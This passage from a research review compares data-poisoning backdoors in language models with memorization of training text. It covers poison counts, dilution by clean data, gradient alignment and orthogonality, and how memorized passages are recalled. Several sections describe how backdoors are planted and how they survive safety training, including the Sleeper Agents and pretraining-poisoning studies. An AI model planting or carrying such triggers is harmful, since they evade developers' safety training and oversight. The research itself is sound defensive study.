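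The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings and the behaviour. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number needed for 80 per cent success fell from 90 to 20. *TARE* (2026) reproduced the plateau at 250 documents in a different set-up and found no further gain up to 5,000. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, a complex behaviour that had to survive several later stages of training. With 0.1 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus poisoned, success rose from 13.1 per cent in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 92.7 per cent in one with 4 billion, counting a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With 0.0005 per cent poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model's success rate was still above zero. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained a similar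 amount of text, 420,000 tokens, and were enough to break a model's output completely.

Backdoors also fade with further training on clean text. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models this way, the attack success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every version started with a success rate near 100 per cent. In Llama, training on 100,000 harmless examples after the poisoned ones brought the rate close to zero.

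### Memorized text: the same copies in a larger corpus

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart for memorization. The researchers planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned each text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies, and searched the rest of the corpus for overlapping text to keep these counts accurate. Both corpora contained the same planted material, which made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller and 0.016 per cent of the larger. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on these corpora.

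With equal numbers of copies, memorization was weaker after training on the larger corpus in nearly every test. The 8-billion-weight models memorized texts from fewer copies than the smaller ones did. The table gives the results for the 1-billion-weight model and the larger corpus. The figures are the percentage of comparisons in which a planted text had a lower loss than a similar text left out of training, so 50 means no detectable difference:

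| Copies | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 51 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | 56 | 52 |
| 16 | 55 | 70 | 58 |
| 64 | 73 | 93 | 75 |
| 256 | almost 100 | 100 | 100 |

A single copy had almost no effect here, though it did raise accuracy on some test questions in the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 paper on studying training dynamics, concludes from earlier work that word-for-word memorization takes considerable repetition. Apparent cases of memorization from one copy often turn out to be text that the model pieced together from templates or common patterns.

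Wei and colleagues conclude that the frequency of a text relative to the size of the corpus determines how well a model memorizes it. Taken literally, this means that 4 copies among 100 billion tokens should have the same effect as 20 copies among 500 billion. Their experiments include no such matched pair, because each copy count is four times the previous one while the corpora differ by a factor of five, and they don't test whether the effect is exactly proportional. They do show that a model memorizes a fixed number of copies less well when more clean data dilutes them.

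Wei and colleagues' own timing experiments show that relative frequency can't be the whole explanation. They trained six more models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, inserting the copies only during one half or one quarter of training. Every run used the same number of copies and the same corpus size. The model that saw the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, whereas the one that saw them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. For texts with 256 copies, memorization rose as the model saw the copies, peaked once it had seen them all and then declined.

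*Apertus* (2025), a report on an open family of models, gives weak evidence of the reverse. Book passages inserted in the first 9 trillion tokens of training seemed more strongly memorized than passages inserted in the next 3 trillion. But those models were trained with a loss that skips some tokens to prevent memorization, and they didn't reproduce the passages even after 128 exposures. The *Hubble* runs are better evidence of how timing affects memorization in ordinary training.

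### How forgetting could produce both patterns

A dependence on relative frequency and a dependence on absolute number could both come from the same process. Suppose that every exposure to a text or a trigger adds one unit to the strength of what the model has learned, and that this strength halves every h training steps. If c exposures fall at random over T steps, the expected strength at the end is

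strength = c × h / (T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

When h is much shorter than the training run, the last factor is close to 1 and the strength is proportional to c/T, the frequency of the exposures. When h is much longer than the run, almost nothing fades and the strength is close to c, however much clean data the model has seen.

The *Hubble* runs took 48,000 steps on the smaller corpus and 238,500 on the larger. For 100 exposures, the formula gives:

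| Half-life | Strength after 48,000 steps | Strength after 238,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 15 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 98 | 92 |

An experimenter would report strong dilution in the first row and a nearly constant number of required examples in the second, although the model stored both in the same way. The success rate can also hide dilution, because once a trigger works almost every time, its association with the behaviour can weaken considerably before the rate drops.

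The measurements fit this account loosely. The planted texts in *Hubble* faded once copies stopped appearing in the training data, while the German backdoor in Pythia faded slowly. But the two experiments used different models, learning rates and measures, and the backdoor's logarithmic decline has no fixed half-life. A difference in how fast backdoors and memorized texts fade would be enough to produce the contrast between Souly and colleagues' results and those of Wei and colleagues. That contrast is therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism, though the calculation doesn't establish that there is one.

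### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

Forgetting can't explain why clean examples make a backdoor stronger, an effect that the three-weight model reproduced. To measure this effect, Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German. Another copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered Michael in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

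The lists can carry a preference for German because a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through apparently unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning. The same 5,000 lists still gave 0 per cent after as many steps as the largest mixture had taken, so longer training doesn't explain the rise. A larger dataset doesn't explain it either, because 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave at most 4 per cent. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent were poisoned, and it was zero when all or none were. A second set of runs gave a lower rate at that point and peaked with 35 per cent poisoned, so the position of the maximum is uncertain.

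Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in an image classifier, without subliminal learning. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these and on ordinary images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled almost all patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, but only 9.8 per cent of patched images of the other digits. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised that figure to 60.5 per cent, while adding 9,000 of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent. The classifier learned the poisoned images with or without the extra clean data, but those data changed how often the patch worked on other digits.

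They model the ambiguity about which feature matters with a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Let θ be the amount of the trait in the poisoned replies, b₁ the part of it that the model attributes to the task (continuing number lists) and b₂ the part it attributes to the trigger (the name Michael). With n poisoned and m clean examples, and ignoring random noise, training minimizes

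n(θ − b₁ − b₂)² + m b₁² + a b₁² + c b₂²

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean ones, which contain the task but not the name and should show none of the trait. The last two terms are the penalty. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the network represents the task far more strongly than a single name, so a small change in weights is enough to attach the trait to the task. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

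n(θ − b₁ − b₂) = (m + a) b₁ = c b₂

and solving for the trigger's share gives

b₂ / θ = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + m))

In an ordinary conversation the task is absent, so only the part attached to the name can show. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the trait then divides up as follows, with rounded figures:

| Clean examples | Attached to the name | Attached to the task | Not learned |
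|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 19% | 19% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 1% | 23% |

As in the three-weight model, clean examples move the trait from the task to the trigger. The similarity between 76 and the measured 72 per cent is not meaningful, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration and the regression measures the strength of a trait rather than the rate of German replies.

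The shape of the formula is more informative. However many clean examples there are, the trigger's share can't exceed 1 / (1 + c/n), so too few poisoned examples can't produce a strong backdoor. Consistent with this, with 100,000 clean examples, the rate of German replies was 0 per cent for 400 poisoned examples, 18 per cent for 500 and 70 per cent for 1,500. Clean data from a different task shouldn't help, and the rate was 0 per cent when general instruction data replaced the number lists. Clarke and colleagues also found that removing the names from all examples reduced the rate to zero in all nine settings they tried.

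The regression also wrongly implies that poisoned examples alone never attach more than about 3 per cent of the trait to the name. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more of them with no clean data. Nor does the regression account for batches. In the experiments, 500 poisoned examples stopped working when there was much less than one per batch on average, and adding clean data then weakened the backdoor. This limit can't apply to all backdoors, because Souly and colleagues backdoored a 13-billion-weight model with only about one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch.

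Souly and colleagues' training data probably included the necessary contrast from the start. Each poisoned document began with normal text and turned into gibberish only after the trigger, and their Llama dataset paired every poisoned request with a refused request that lacked the trigger. Unlike the number lists, their poisoned examples also showed the unwanted behaviour openly.

### Clean replies that contain the trigger

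Clean data can also weaken a backdoor directly. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied inoculation prompting, a method for training on data that mix wanted and unwanted behaviour. During training, a prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model will link it to the prompt and behave well when the prompt is absent. The prompt therefore works much like a trigger. In six experiments with different models and behaviours, the researchers replaced up to half of the bad replies under this prompt with clean ones and left the rest of the training data unchanged. The unwanted behaviour under the prompt fell roughly in line with the share of bad replies that remained, though a good deal of it survived. The researchers call this effect backdoor dilution.

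The same regression predicts a decline of this kind. If a share x of the n examples with the trigger has clean replies, the average amount of the trait in those examples falls from θ to (1 − x)θ. Nothing else in the equations changes, so the part attached to the trigger also shrinks by the factor 1 − x. In the last row of the table, replacing half of the poisoned replies with clean ones would reduce that part from 76 to 38 per cent.

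Whether the clean data contain the trigger therefore matters more than how much clean data there is. From clean lists for Alice, the model learns that number lists in general don't call for German, which strengthens the link between German and Michael. Clean lists for Michael would contradict that link. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used both effects in another experiment. They added a password to the prompt and also trained the model on clean replies to prompts with a wrong password. The unwanted behaviour then appeared mainly with the correct password.

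Dymkiewicz and colleagues' dilution experiment isn't fully comparable with the one by Clarke and colleagues, because it replaced bad replies instead of adding clean ones, so the number of bad examples fell along with their share. Its trigger was also a plain request for the behaviour, which a model that follows instructions might obey to some extent without any poisoned training. Clean data can weaken a backdoor even without containing its trigger, by opposing the behaviour itself. After Souly and colleagues had poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate sharply, and at least 100 brought it below 30 per cent.

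This suggests another reason why memorized text is easier to dilute than a backdoor. The cue for a book passage is its opening words, most of which also occur throughout the clean data, followed by other words. An invented trigger, like the unused coordinate in the three-weight model, is almost absent from clean data. Consistent with this idea, *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports that canaries made of rare tokens were easier to memorize than model-written text or random tokens. If a rare cue is what protects a backdoor, a private record with an equally rare cue should resist dilution just as well.

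### One exact string or a rule

Some of the difference between the two kinds of experiment must come from how they measure success. In the strictest *Hubble* test, the model receives the first 50 tokens of a passage and has to produce the next 100 exactly. If it gets each token right with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, it passes only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent of the time. A model with the gibberish backdoor passes by producing any gibberish, so it only needs to connect the trigger with a general change in its output, not store any of the random tokens in its training data. The German backdoor likewise uses an ability the model already has.

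Even within one model, the number of copies that seems necessary for memorization can change severalfold with the choice of measure. In the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model trained on the smaller corpus, loss on Wikipedia passages showed significant memorization at 4 copies, but exact reproduction did not until 16. That fourfold difference is as large as the range of clean data in Souly and colleagues' runs at a fixed model size. The choice of measure can't explain everything, though, because *Hubble* also found dilution with loss, the more sensitive measure.

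The two studies also used different kinds of examples. Wei and colleagues mostly repeated one string exactly, whereas Souly and colleagues showed one rule in hundreds of different documents. Another *Hubble* experiment helps to separate the effects of repetition and variety. In it, Wei and colleagues replaced the exact copies of each biography with paraphrases that stated the same facts. Given the rest of a biography and several options for a missing fact, the 8-billion-weight model chose correctly 89 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent with exact copies. But when given only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies, as long as there were many paraphrases. Variety thus made the facts easier to retrieve from new prompts, and a backdoor's trigger also has to work in new prompts.

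Training on paraphrases did not always help. The 1-billion-weight model couldn't write out the facts afterward, and neither model did better on the original exam questions after training on paraphrased ones. But the biographies show that memorized content can become more like a backdoor when the examples vary. Regularity may also help, since Sakarvadia and colleagues' small models learned backdoor sequences faster than sequences with random noise.

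*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines poisoning with leakage of training text. It kept the number of poisoned examples at 100 while the fine-tuning dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. The rate of near-verbatim leakage stayed between 6.5 and 7.5 per cent in one setting and between 6.0 and 6.3 per cent in another. So adding unpoisoned data doesn't always dilute the effect of poisoning, even when that effect is measured by how much text the model reproduces. However, fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is short and leaves the model little time to forget.

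The fairest comparison would plant strings and rules in the same model. Bordt and Pawelczyk came close by running ten experiments at once in a model with about 1.5 billion weights, trained on 210 billion tokens. Raising the number of copies of a rare-token canary from 1 to 16 doubled its measured privacy risk. Inserting test questions 4 times raised accuracy by about one percentage point, and inserting them 144 times raised it by 19. The model also learned a backdoor that made it reveal much more of its prompt when the trigger was present. A separate test found negligible interference between the experiments, so one model can evidently hold both canaries and backdoors. But the poisoned material made up about 0.11 per cent of the training data, hundreds of times the share that was enough for the gibberish backdoor in a 13-billion-weight model. The run also used only one corpus size, so we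 can't tell from it whether the canaries and the backdoor would have weakened at the same rate in a larger one.

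## Training records: why some learned content survives further training

Memorized text and backdoors may have behaved differently in the insertion experiments because they fade at different rates. To find out why learned content fades, researchers can use checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training, to work out which updates strengthen the content and which erase it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did this for memorized text in the Pythia models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Researchers who study backdoors have more often trained a poisoned model further and checked whether the trigger still worked.

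### Splitting up a change in loss

A training step moves the weights by the sum of several parts. Each text in the batch contributes one part, momentum (movement that the optimizer carries over from earlier steps) contributes another, and so does weight decay. Eichin and colleagues calculate how much each part changes the loss on a particular text x. If u is one of the parts that the step subtracts from the weights, then

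change in the loss on x due to u = −Φ · u = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

Here Φ is the gradient of the loss on x, averaged along the straight path from the old weights to the new ones. The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Because of the averaging, the contributions of all the parts add up exactly to the total change in the loss.

The first factor, ‖Φ‖, is the sensitivity of the loss on x to changes in the weights. The second is the size of the update. The cosine is the gradient alignment, which is positive if the update lowers the loss on x and negative if it raises it. If the alignment is zero, even a large update leaves the model's prediction of x unchanged.

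Some invented numbers illustrate how strongly alignment affects forgetting. Suppose the sensitivity is 2. One training step on x moves the weights by 0.001 with an alignment of 0.35, which lowers the loss on x by 2 × 0.001 × 0.35 = 0.0007. In every later step, the other texts together move the weights by 0.01 with an alignment of −0.001, which raises the loss on x by 2 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00002. The gain is gone after 35 steps, so x has to recur about every 35 steps to stay memorized. With an alignment of −0.00001, the gain would last 3,500 steps. With an alignment of zero, it would last indefinitely, as it does without weight decay in the linear model with an unused coordinate.

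### Recited and recollected text in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights and describe the one with 1 billion in most detail. They count a text as memorized if the final model, given 32 tokens of it, reproduces the next 32. They call memorized text "recited" if it occurs more than five times in the training data and "recollected" otherwise. Two control groups contain texts that the model can't complete, one with frequent texts and the other with rare ones. Each of the four groups has only 32 sequences.

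Eichin and colleagues simulated the updates instead of replaying the original training. At each checkpoint, they took 1,024 texts from the end of Pythia's training data, added the sequences under study and computed the step the optimizer would take on this batch. Pythia's developers had not published the optimizer's internal state, so they left out momentum and estimated another part of the state from 256 further texts. The results therefore describe how a step would affect a text at that checkpoint, not what happened when the model processed that text during the original training.

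For the model with 1 billion weights, the average alignments over most of training were:

| Group | Alignment with the text's own update | Alignment with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and increasingly so |
| Recollected | about 0.25 | about 0 |
| Controls | about 0.18 | about 0 |

A text's alignment with its own update is well below 1 because Pythia's optimizer rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which changes the gradient's direction.

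Eichin and colleagues conclude that other training data constantly overwrites recited text, so the model needs many copies to restore it. Weight decay also works against recited text. Recollected text lies in directions that other data barely affects, so a few copies are enough. The overwriting is concentrated in the model's lowest layers, where the loss on memorized text is also most sensitive to changes in the weights. This account fits the *Hubble* timing experiment, in which the model's memory of repeated texts faded once their copies stopped appearing.

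Interference is also about zero for the controls, so a lack of interference doesn't make a model memorize a text. It only protects what the model has already learned. Recollected text differs from the controls in its higher alignment with its own update, meaning that each exposure moves the weights in a more useful direction.

The contrast between recited and recollected text may partly result from how the groups were formed. A rare text entered the recollected group only if the final model could still complete it, and would have ended up among the controls if other data had overwritten it. The low interference may therefore reflect this selection rather than a general property of rare text. Repetition alone could also produce the negative alignment of recited text. If a text keeps recurring and its loss stays roughly level, each recurrence lowers the loss and the training in between must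 raise it again. Measuring the same text with different numbers of copies would show how much of the contrast is due to repetition.

The alignments do carry information that the loss lacks. Eichin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict which of the 128 sequences the final model would memorize. At step 10,000, its accuracy was 84.4 per cent using only the loss and 90.6 per cent when it also used the sensitivity, update size and alignments, a difference of eight sequences. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, the additional measures raised accuracy more, from 77.3 to 88.3 per cent.

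They also found that the overwriting weakens as models get larger. In the largest ones, weight decay even works slightly in favour of memorized text on average. This could help explain why the larger *Hubble* models memorized texts from fewer copies.

### Personal data that becomes extractable again

A model can also start producing a text again after it has stopped. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion weights) on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each only once. After each tenth of training, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from the web and searched its answers for these addresses.

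Borkar and colleagues report that their model kept losing addresses it had produced at an earlier checkpoint. Some came back later, although the model had not seen them again. According to the researchers, this happened when newer training text shared word sequences with the address. Other addresses didn't appear at the first checkpoint after the model had seen them but did at a later one. The researchers call this assisted memorization. Late in training, these addresses outnumbered those that appeared immediately by about three to one.

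To test whether assisted memorization was just delayed memorization, the researchers took four such addresses and repeated the intervening training with different text. The addresses became extractable in only about 36 per cent of these trials, so the choice of text mattered. The researchers then removed all text containing the names in an address from the stretch of training before that address first appeared, and retrained the model on the rest. Only 10 of 177 addresses were still extractable.

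Many of the 177 addresses might have disappeared after any change in the training data, which weakens that result. If an address appears in only 36 per cent of trials with different text, about 114 would be expected to disappear. In fact 167 did, which still suggests that the overlapping names were a cause. The comparison is rough, because the 36 per cent comes from four addresses and the filter replaced only part of the text. Both tests also concerned assisted memorization. For addresses that the model had produced and then stopped producing, the only evidence is that overlap accompanied their return.

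The model may also have guessed some of the addresses, since many consist of a first name, a last name and a familiar domain. A counterfactual comparison would show how many it guessed.

Training on other data doesn't always weaken memorized content. When Borkar and colleagues retrained GPT-2-XL with ten times as many addresses in total, sampling from the model produced up to 7.5 times as many of the original ones. In Pythia, Eichin and colleagues found that an update on one recited text tended to lower the loss on other recited texts. Later data that is similar to a memorized record can therefore align positively with it, even if most data aligns negatively or not at all.

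### Backdoors after safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues drew attention to backdoors that survive further training. They fine-tuned models to repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the public was using the model, and to answer normally otherwise. Standard safety training, including training on helpful answers and on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, did not remove the backdoor.

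Other researchers later replicated the experiment with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and got mixed results. All their backdoors worked every time at first. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers then removed some of them, depending on the model, the optimizer used to plant the backdoor, and how the researchers had produced the normal answers in the poisoned dataset. Backdoors didn't last as long if these answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a private scratchpad, which is the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found.

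Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers removed the backdoor from every version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, which the researchers could not explain. So a backdoor, like an email address, can disappear from a model's output while remaining in its weights. The similarity is limited, though, because Borkar and colleagues could link many of the addresses to particular later text.

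The *Sleeper Agents* models and their Llama counterparts received large amounts of poisoned data after pretraining. An outsider who plants text on the web would instead reach a model through its pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this route in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which were poisoned, then turned them into chatbots by fine-tuning them on good answers and on preferences between answers.

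Three of their attacks used a trigger to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with harmful requests, respectively. A fourth made the model favour a certain product or believe a false claim, but it had no trigger and so was not a backdoor. All but the harmful-request attack still had a measurable effect in the finished chatbot. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts and persisted even when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned. When given the trigger, models with more than 1 billion weights repeated more of their prompts than clean models did when given a handwritten request for the prompt.

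One possible reason for the exception is that the chatbot training included harmful requests with safe answers. These examples train directly against complying with harmful requests, just as Souly and colleagues' English answers to German questions trained against switching into German, but they don't train against producing gibberish after an odd string. Another possibility is that the models never properly learned to comply in the first place. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that models with so little pretraining may be unable to learn such a complex pattern, and they could not measure the success of most of their attacks before the chatbot training because the models did not yet hold conversations. The trigger still changed the answers drastically, often making them incoherent, so the training had not completely erased its effect.

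### Are backdoor and clean gradients orthogonal?

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, explain persistence in image classifiers by the absence of interference. Let f(x, θ) be the model's output on an image x that contains the trigger, θ₁ the weights after the model has learned the backdoor, and θ₂ the weights after further clean training. If the weights don't move too far, then

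f(x, θ₂) − f(x, θ₁) ≈ ∇f(x, θ₁) · (θ₂ − θ₁)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If this gradient is orthogonal (perpendicular) to the total movement of the weights, the right side is zero and the model responds to the trigger as before. If the directions are only roughly orthogonal, the backdoor may weaken, and the researchers prove an upper limit on its later error that rises with the overlap between backdoor and clean gradients.

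In their most direct test of persistence, the researchers trained a classifier on poisoned photographs for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and then on clean ones for 100. Its accuracy on clean images rose from 73 to 91 per cent, while the backdoor's success rate stayed at 100 per cent. They tested only one kind of backdoor this way. In their larger comparison of attacks, the poisoned images stayed in the training data throughout, so a high success rate at the end doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive further training on clean data.

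The measured angles are weaker evidence for the explanation than this experiment. In the larger comparison, the angle between the average gradients on clean and poisoned images was between 61 and 79 degrees for all but one of the attacks. The researchers treat about 70 degrees as orthogonal, following earlier work on neural networks. But the cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34, whereas two random directions among the roughly 11 million weights of this classifier would typically have a cosine of about 1/√11,000,000 ≈ 0.0003. At 0.34, a small gradient-descent step on the clean images would also lower the loss on the poisoned images, so clean training may have helped to maintain the backdoor.

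Orthogonality protects a backdoor only against training that isn't aimed at removing it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that defenses worked worst on backdoors with low orthogonality. Removing suspicious neurons and then fine-tuning cut the success rate of a simple patch trigger from 100 to 1.5 per cent. A backdoor with low orthogonality (an angle of only 43 degrees), whose trigger combined ordinary image features, still worked 91 per cent of the time afterwards. If the backdoor depends on the same features as the clean task, it is harder to remove without damaging the classifier.

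### Or does clean training maintain the backdoor?

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that a backdoor lasts if its gradients are aligned with those of clean data, because each training step on clean data then also reinforces the backdoor. They planted two triggers in a language model with half a billion weights that classified film reviews, then fine-tuned it on clean reviews. The success rate of an ordinary trigger, with a cosine similarity of 0.20 between the backdoor and clean gradients, fell from 100 to 70 per cent. A trigger chosen for its high alignment, with a cosine similarity of 0.60, stayed at 100 per cent.

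Two triggers can differ in more than alignment, but other experiments in the paper make the explanation more plausible. The researchers also chose a trigger that gave the attack a high initial success rate, without trying to align its gradients. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, clean fine-tuning reduced this trigger's success rate from 100 to 4 per cent, while the aligned trigger's rate again stayed at 100. They then trained the model with the aligned trigger on programming and mathematics, after which the trigger's success rate was 67 per cent. When the training data also included some clean film reviews, the rate was 100 per cent and the model kept more of its accuracy on its original task. This is what one would expect if training on the clean task preserves the backdoor.

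The cosine of 0.20 is harder to explain. Cui and colleagues call it misalignment and say that clean training conflicts with the backdoor. But a positive cosine, however small, should make a small clean step lower the backdoor's loss. Their own theory offers a possible answer. Under its assumptions, clean training that moves the weights by at most Δ raises the backdoor's loss by no more than

βΔ²/2 − vΔG × cos

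where β reflects how quickly the loss can change, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients and v is a positive constant. This expression is zero or negative only if the cosine is at least βΔ/(2vG). The further training moves the weights, the more alignment it takes to guarantee that the backdoor survives. Below the threshold the guarantee fails, though that doesn't mean the backdoor must fade.

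The measurements also use different gradients. Cui and colleagues compared gradients at the output of the model's last layer, not gradients of the weights. Two tasks could have similar gradients at that output and still change the weights of earlier layers in different directions. Their result therefore shows that a deliberately aligned trigger can persist, but not that alignment explains why persistent backdoors in general survive. They report that ordinary triggers mostly fade.

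### Which explanation fits recollected text?

Orthogonality and alignment need not be rival explanations. In the loss decomposition, a negative alignment between clean updates and learned content erases it, zero leaves it alone and a positive alignment maintains it. The results can be placed on this scale, as long as one doesn't compare the numbers too closely:

| Learned content | Alignment with other or clean data | Where measured | What happened |
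|---|---|---|---|
| Recited text (Eichin and colleagues) | Negative | Weights | Memorized with more than five copies |
| Recollected text (Eichin and colleagues) | About 0 | Weights | Memorized with five copies or fewer |
| Patch trigger in an image classifier (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues) | About 0.3 | Weights | Still worked after clean training |
| Ordinary trigger in a language model (Cui and colleagues) | 0.20 | Last layer's output | Weakened |
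| Aligned trigger in a language model (Cui and colleagues) | 0.60 | Last layer's output | Still worked after clean training |

Recollected text fits the orthogonality explanation, since other data neither erases nor maintains it to any noticeable extent. It may fit better than the image backdoor does, because the backdoor's measured alignment was clearly positive. The email addresses that became extractable after the model trained on similar names fit the alignment explanation more closely. For both the backdoor and the email addresses, clean data that overlaps with the learned content helps it survive or reappear.

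The match with recollected text suggests that some backdoors and some memorized records may last for the same reason, but none of these studies measured both in one model. Eichin and colleagues tested no backdoors, and the two studies that measured backdoor gradients did not test whether their models could recall training text. The models across these studies also range from image classifiers to language models, so a cosine of 0.3 may mean different things in each.

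A direct test would be to apply the loss decomposition to a model that contains both memorized records and backdoors. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs to see which ones survive. Developers could also plant invented records with equally rare cues and the same number of exposures, then compute at every checkpoint how strongly the remaining data worked against the records and the backdoors. If it worked against both to a similar degree, that would favour shared training dynamics. If the backdoors still lasted longer, the explanation would have to lie elsewhere, for instance in a trigger needing less precise storage than a phone number.

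## Looking inside models: how memorized text is stored and recalled

A backdoor trigger may need less precise storage than a phone number. Training records can't settle this because they show how content survives training, but not how the finished model retrieves it. To study retrieval, researchers change a model's prompt, internal values or weights and check whether the model still produces the memorized text. They disagree about whether this text is stored in dedicated neurons, attention heads or weights, or spread across components that do ordinary language modelling.

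### Rare words as cues

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers. They collected 442 paragraphs that the model had memorized, meaning it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. They then replaced one token of the prompt at a time with a random one. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, made the model go wrong after 5 tokens. But replacements disturbed memorized paragraphs less than other paragraphs on average, so recall can be robust to most changes and still depend heavily on a few distinctive words.

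Stoehr and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on each paragraph to find the components involved. For memorized paragraphs, the gradients were concentrated in the lower layers, where Eichin and colleagues also found most of the overwriting during training. Attention head 2 in layer 1 (counting from 0) stood out. Just before the model produced its first new token, this head mostly attended to the rarest words in the prompt. The correlation between a token's frequency rank and the attention it received was −0.97. Most other heads in the layer attended more to punctuation and common words.

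Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may combine a paragraph's rare words into a signature and use it to look up the rest. But they measured the correlation over all their paragraphs, including those the model hadn't memorized, so the head may detect rare words in general, and other components may use its output for recall.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested how much of a memorized passage depends on the prompt that triggers it. They continued training Pythia models from a saved checkpoint, once with new passages inserted into the training data and once without. In a model that had memorized the passages, they replaced the internal value at one prompt token and one layer with a value from unrelated text, then checked whether the next memorized token changed.

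Only some of the later tokens in a passage depended on the prompt, and their share fell as the passage went on. All of them should have depended on it if the prompt triggered recall of the passage as a whole. The others depended on nearby words in ways that resembled syntax. For instance, the object of a sentence depended on its verb, and a closing parenthesis on the opening one. Where a passage had no clear structure, its tokens depended on more of the prompt's relatively rare words. Most of the dependence ran through the middle layers, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that an abstract state of the model triggers recall, rather than an exact string.

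This test can underestimate how much depends on the prompt, because two prompt words that carry the same information can substitute for each other.

### How much of a passage does a model need to store?

Huang and colleagues' control model was not trained on the inserted passages, but it still correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens in them. A model may therefore need to store only the parts of a memorized passage that it couldn't otherwise predict.

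For the remaining tokens, they copied internal values from the memorizing model into the control model while both processed the same prompt. Copying the values at the last layer produced the next memorized token 85 per cent of the time. But whichever layer they chose, the control model almost never went on to produce four memorized tokens in a row, so no single layer's response to the prompt contained the whole passage.

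They also tested whether the layers themselves had changed. For a feed-forward layer, let p_out be the success rate when the control model receives that layer's output from the memorizing model. Let p_in be the rate when it receives only the layer's input and has to process it with its own weights, and p_none the rate when it receives neither. Then

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

is the share of the layer's effect that the control model can produce with weights that never learned the passage. If the three rates were 60, 40 and 10 per cent, R would be (40 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.6. The measured share was above 0.5 in most layers of a 160-million-weight model, for feed-forward and attention components alike. It fell to about 0.3 in feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, which probably hold more of what is specific to the passages.

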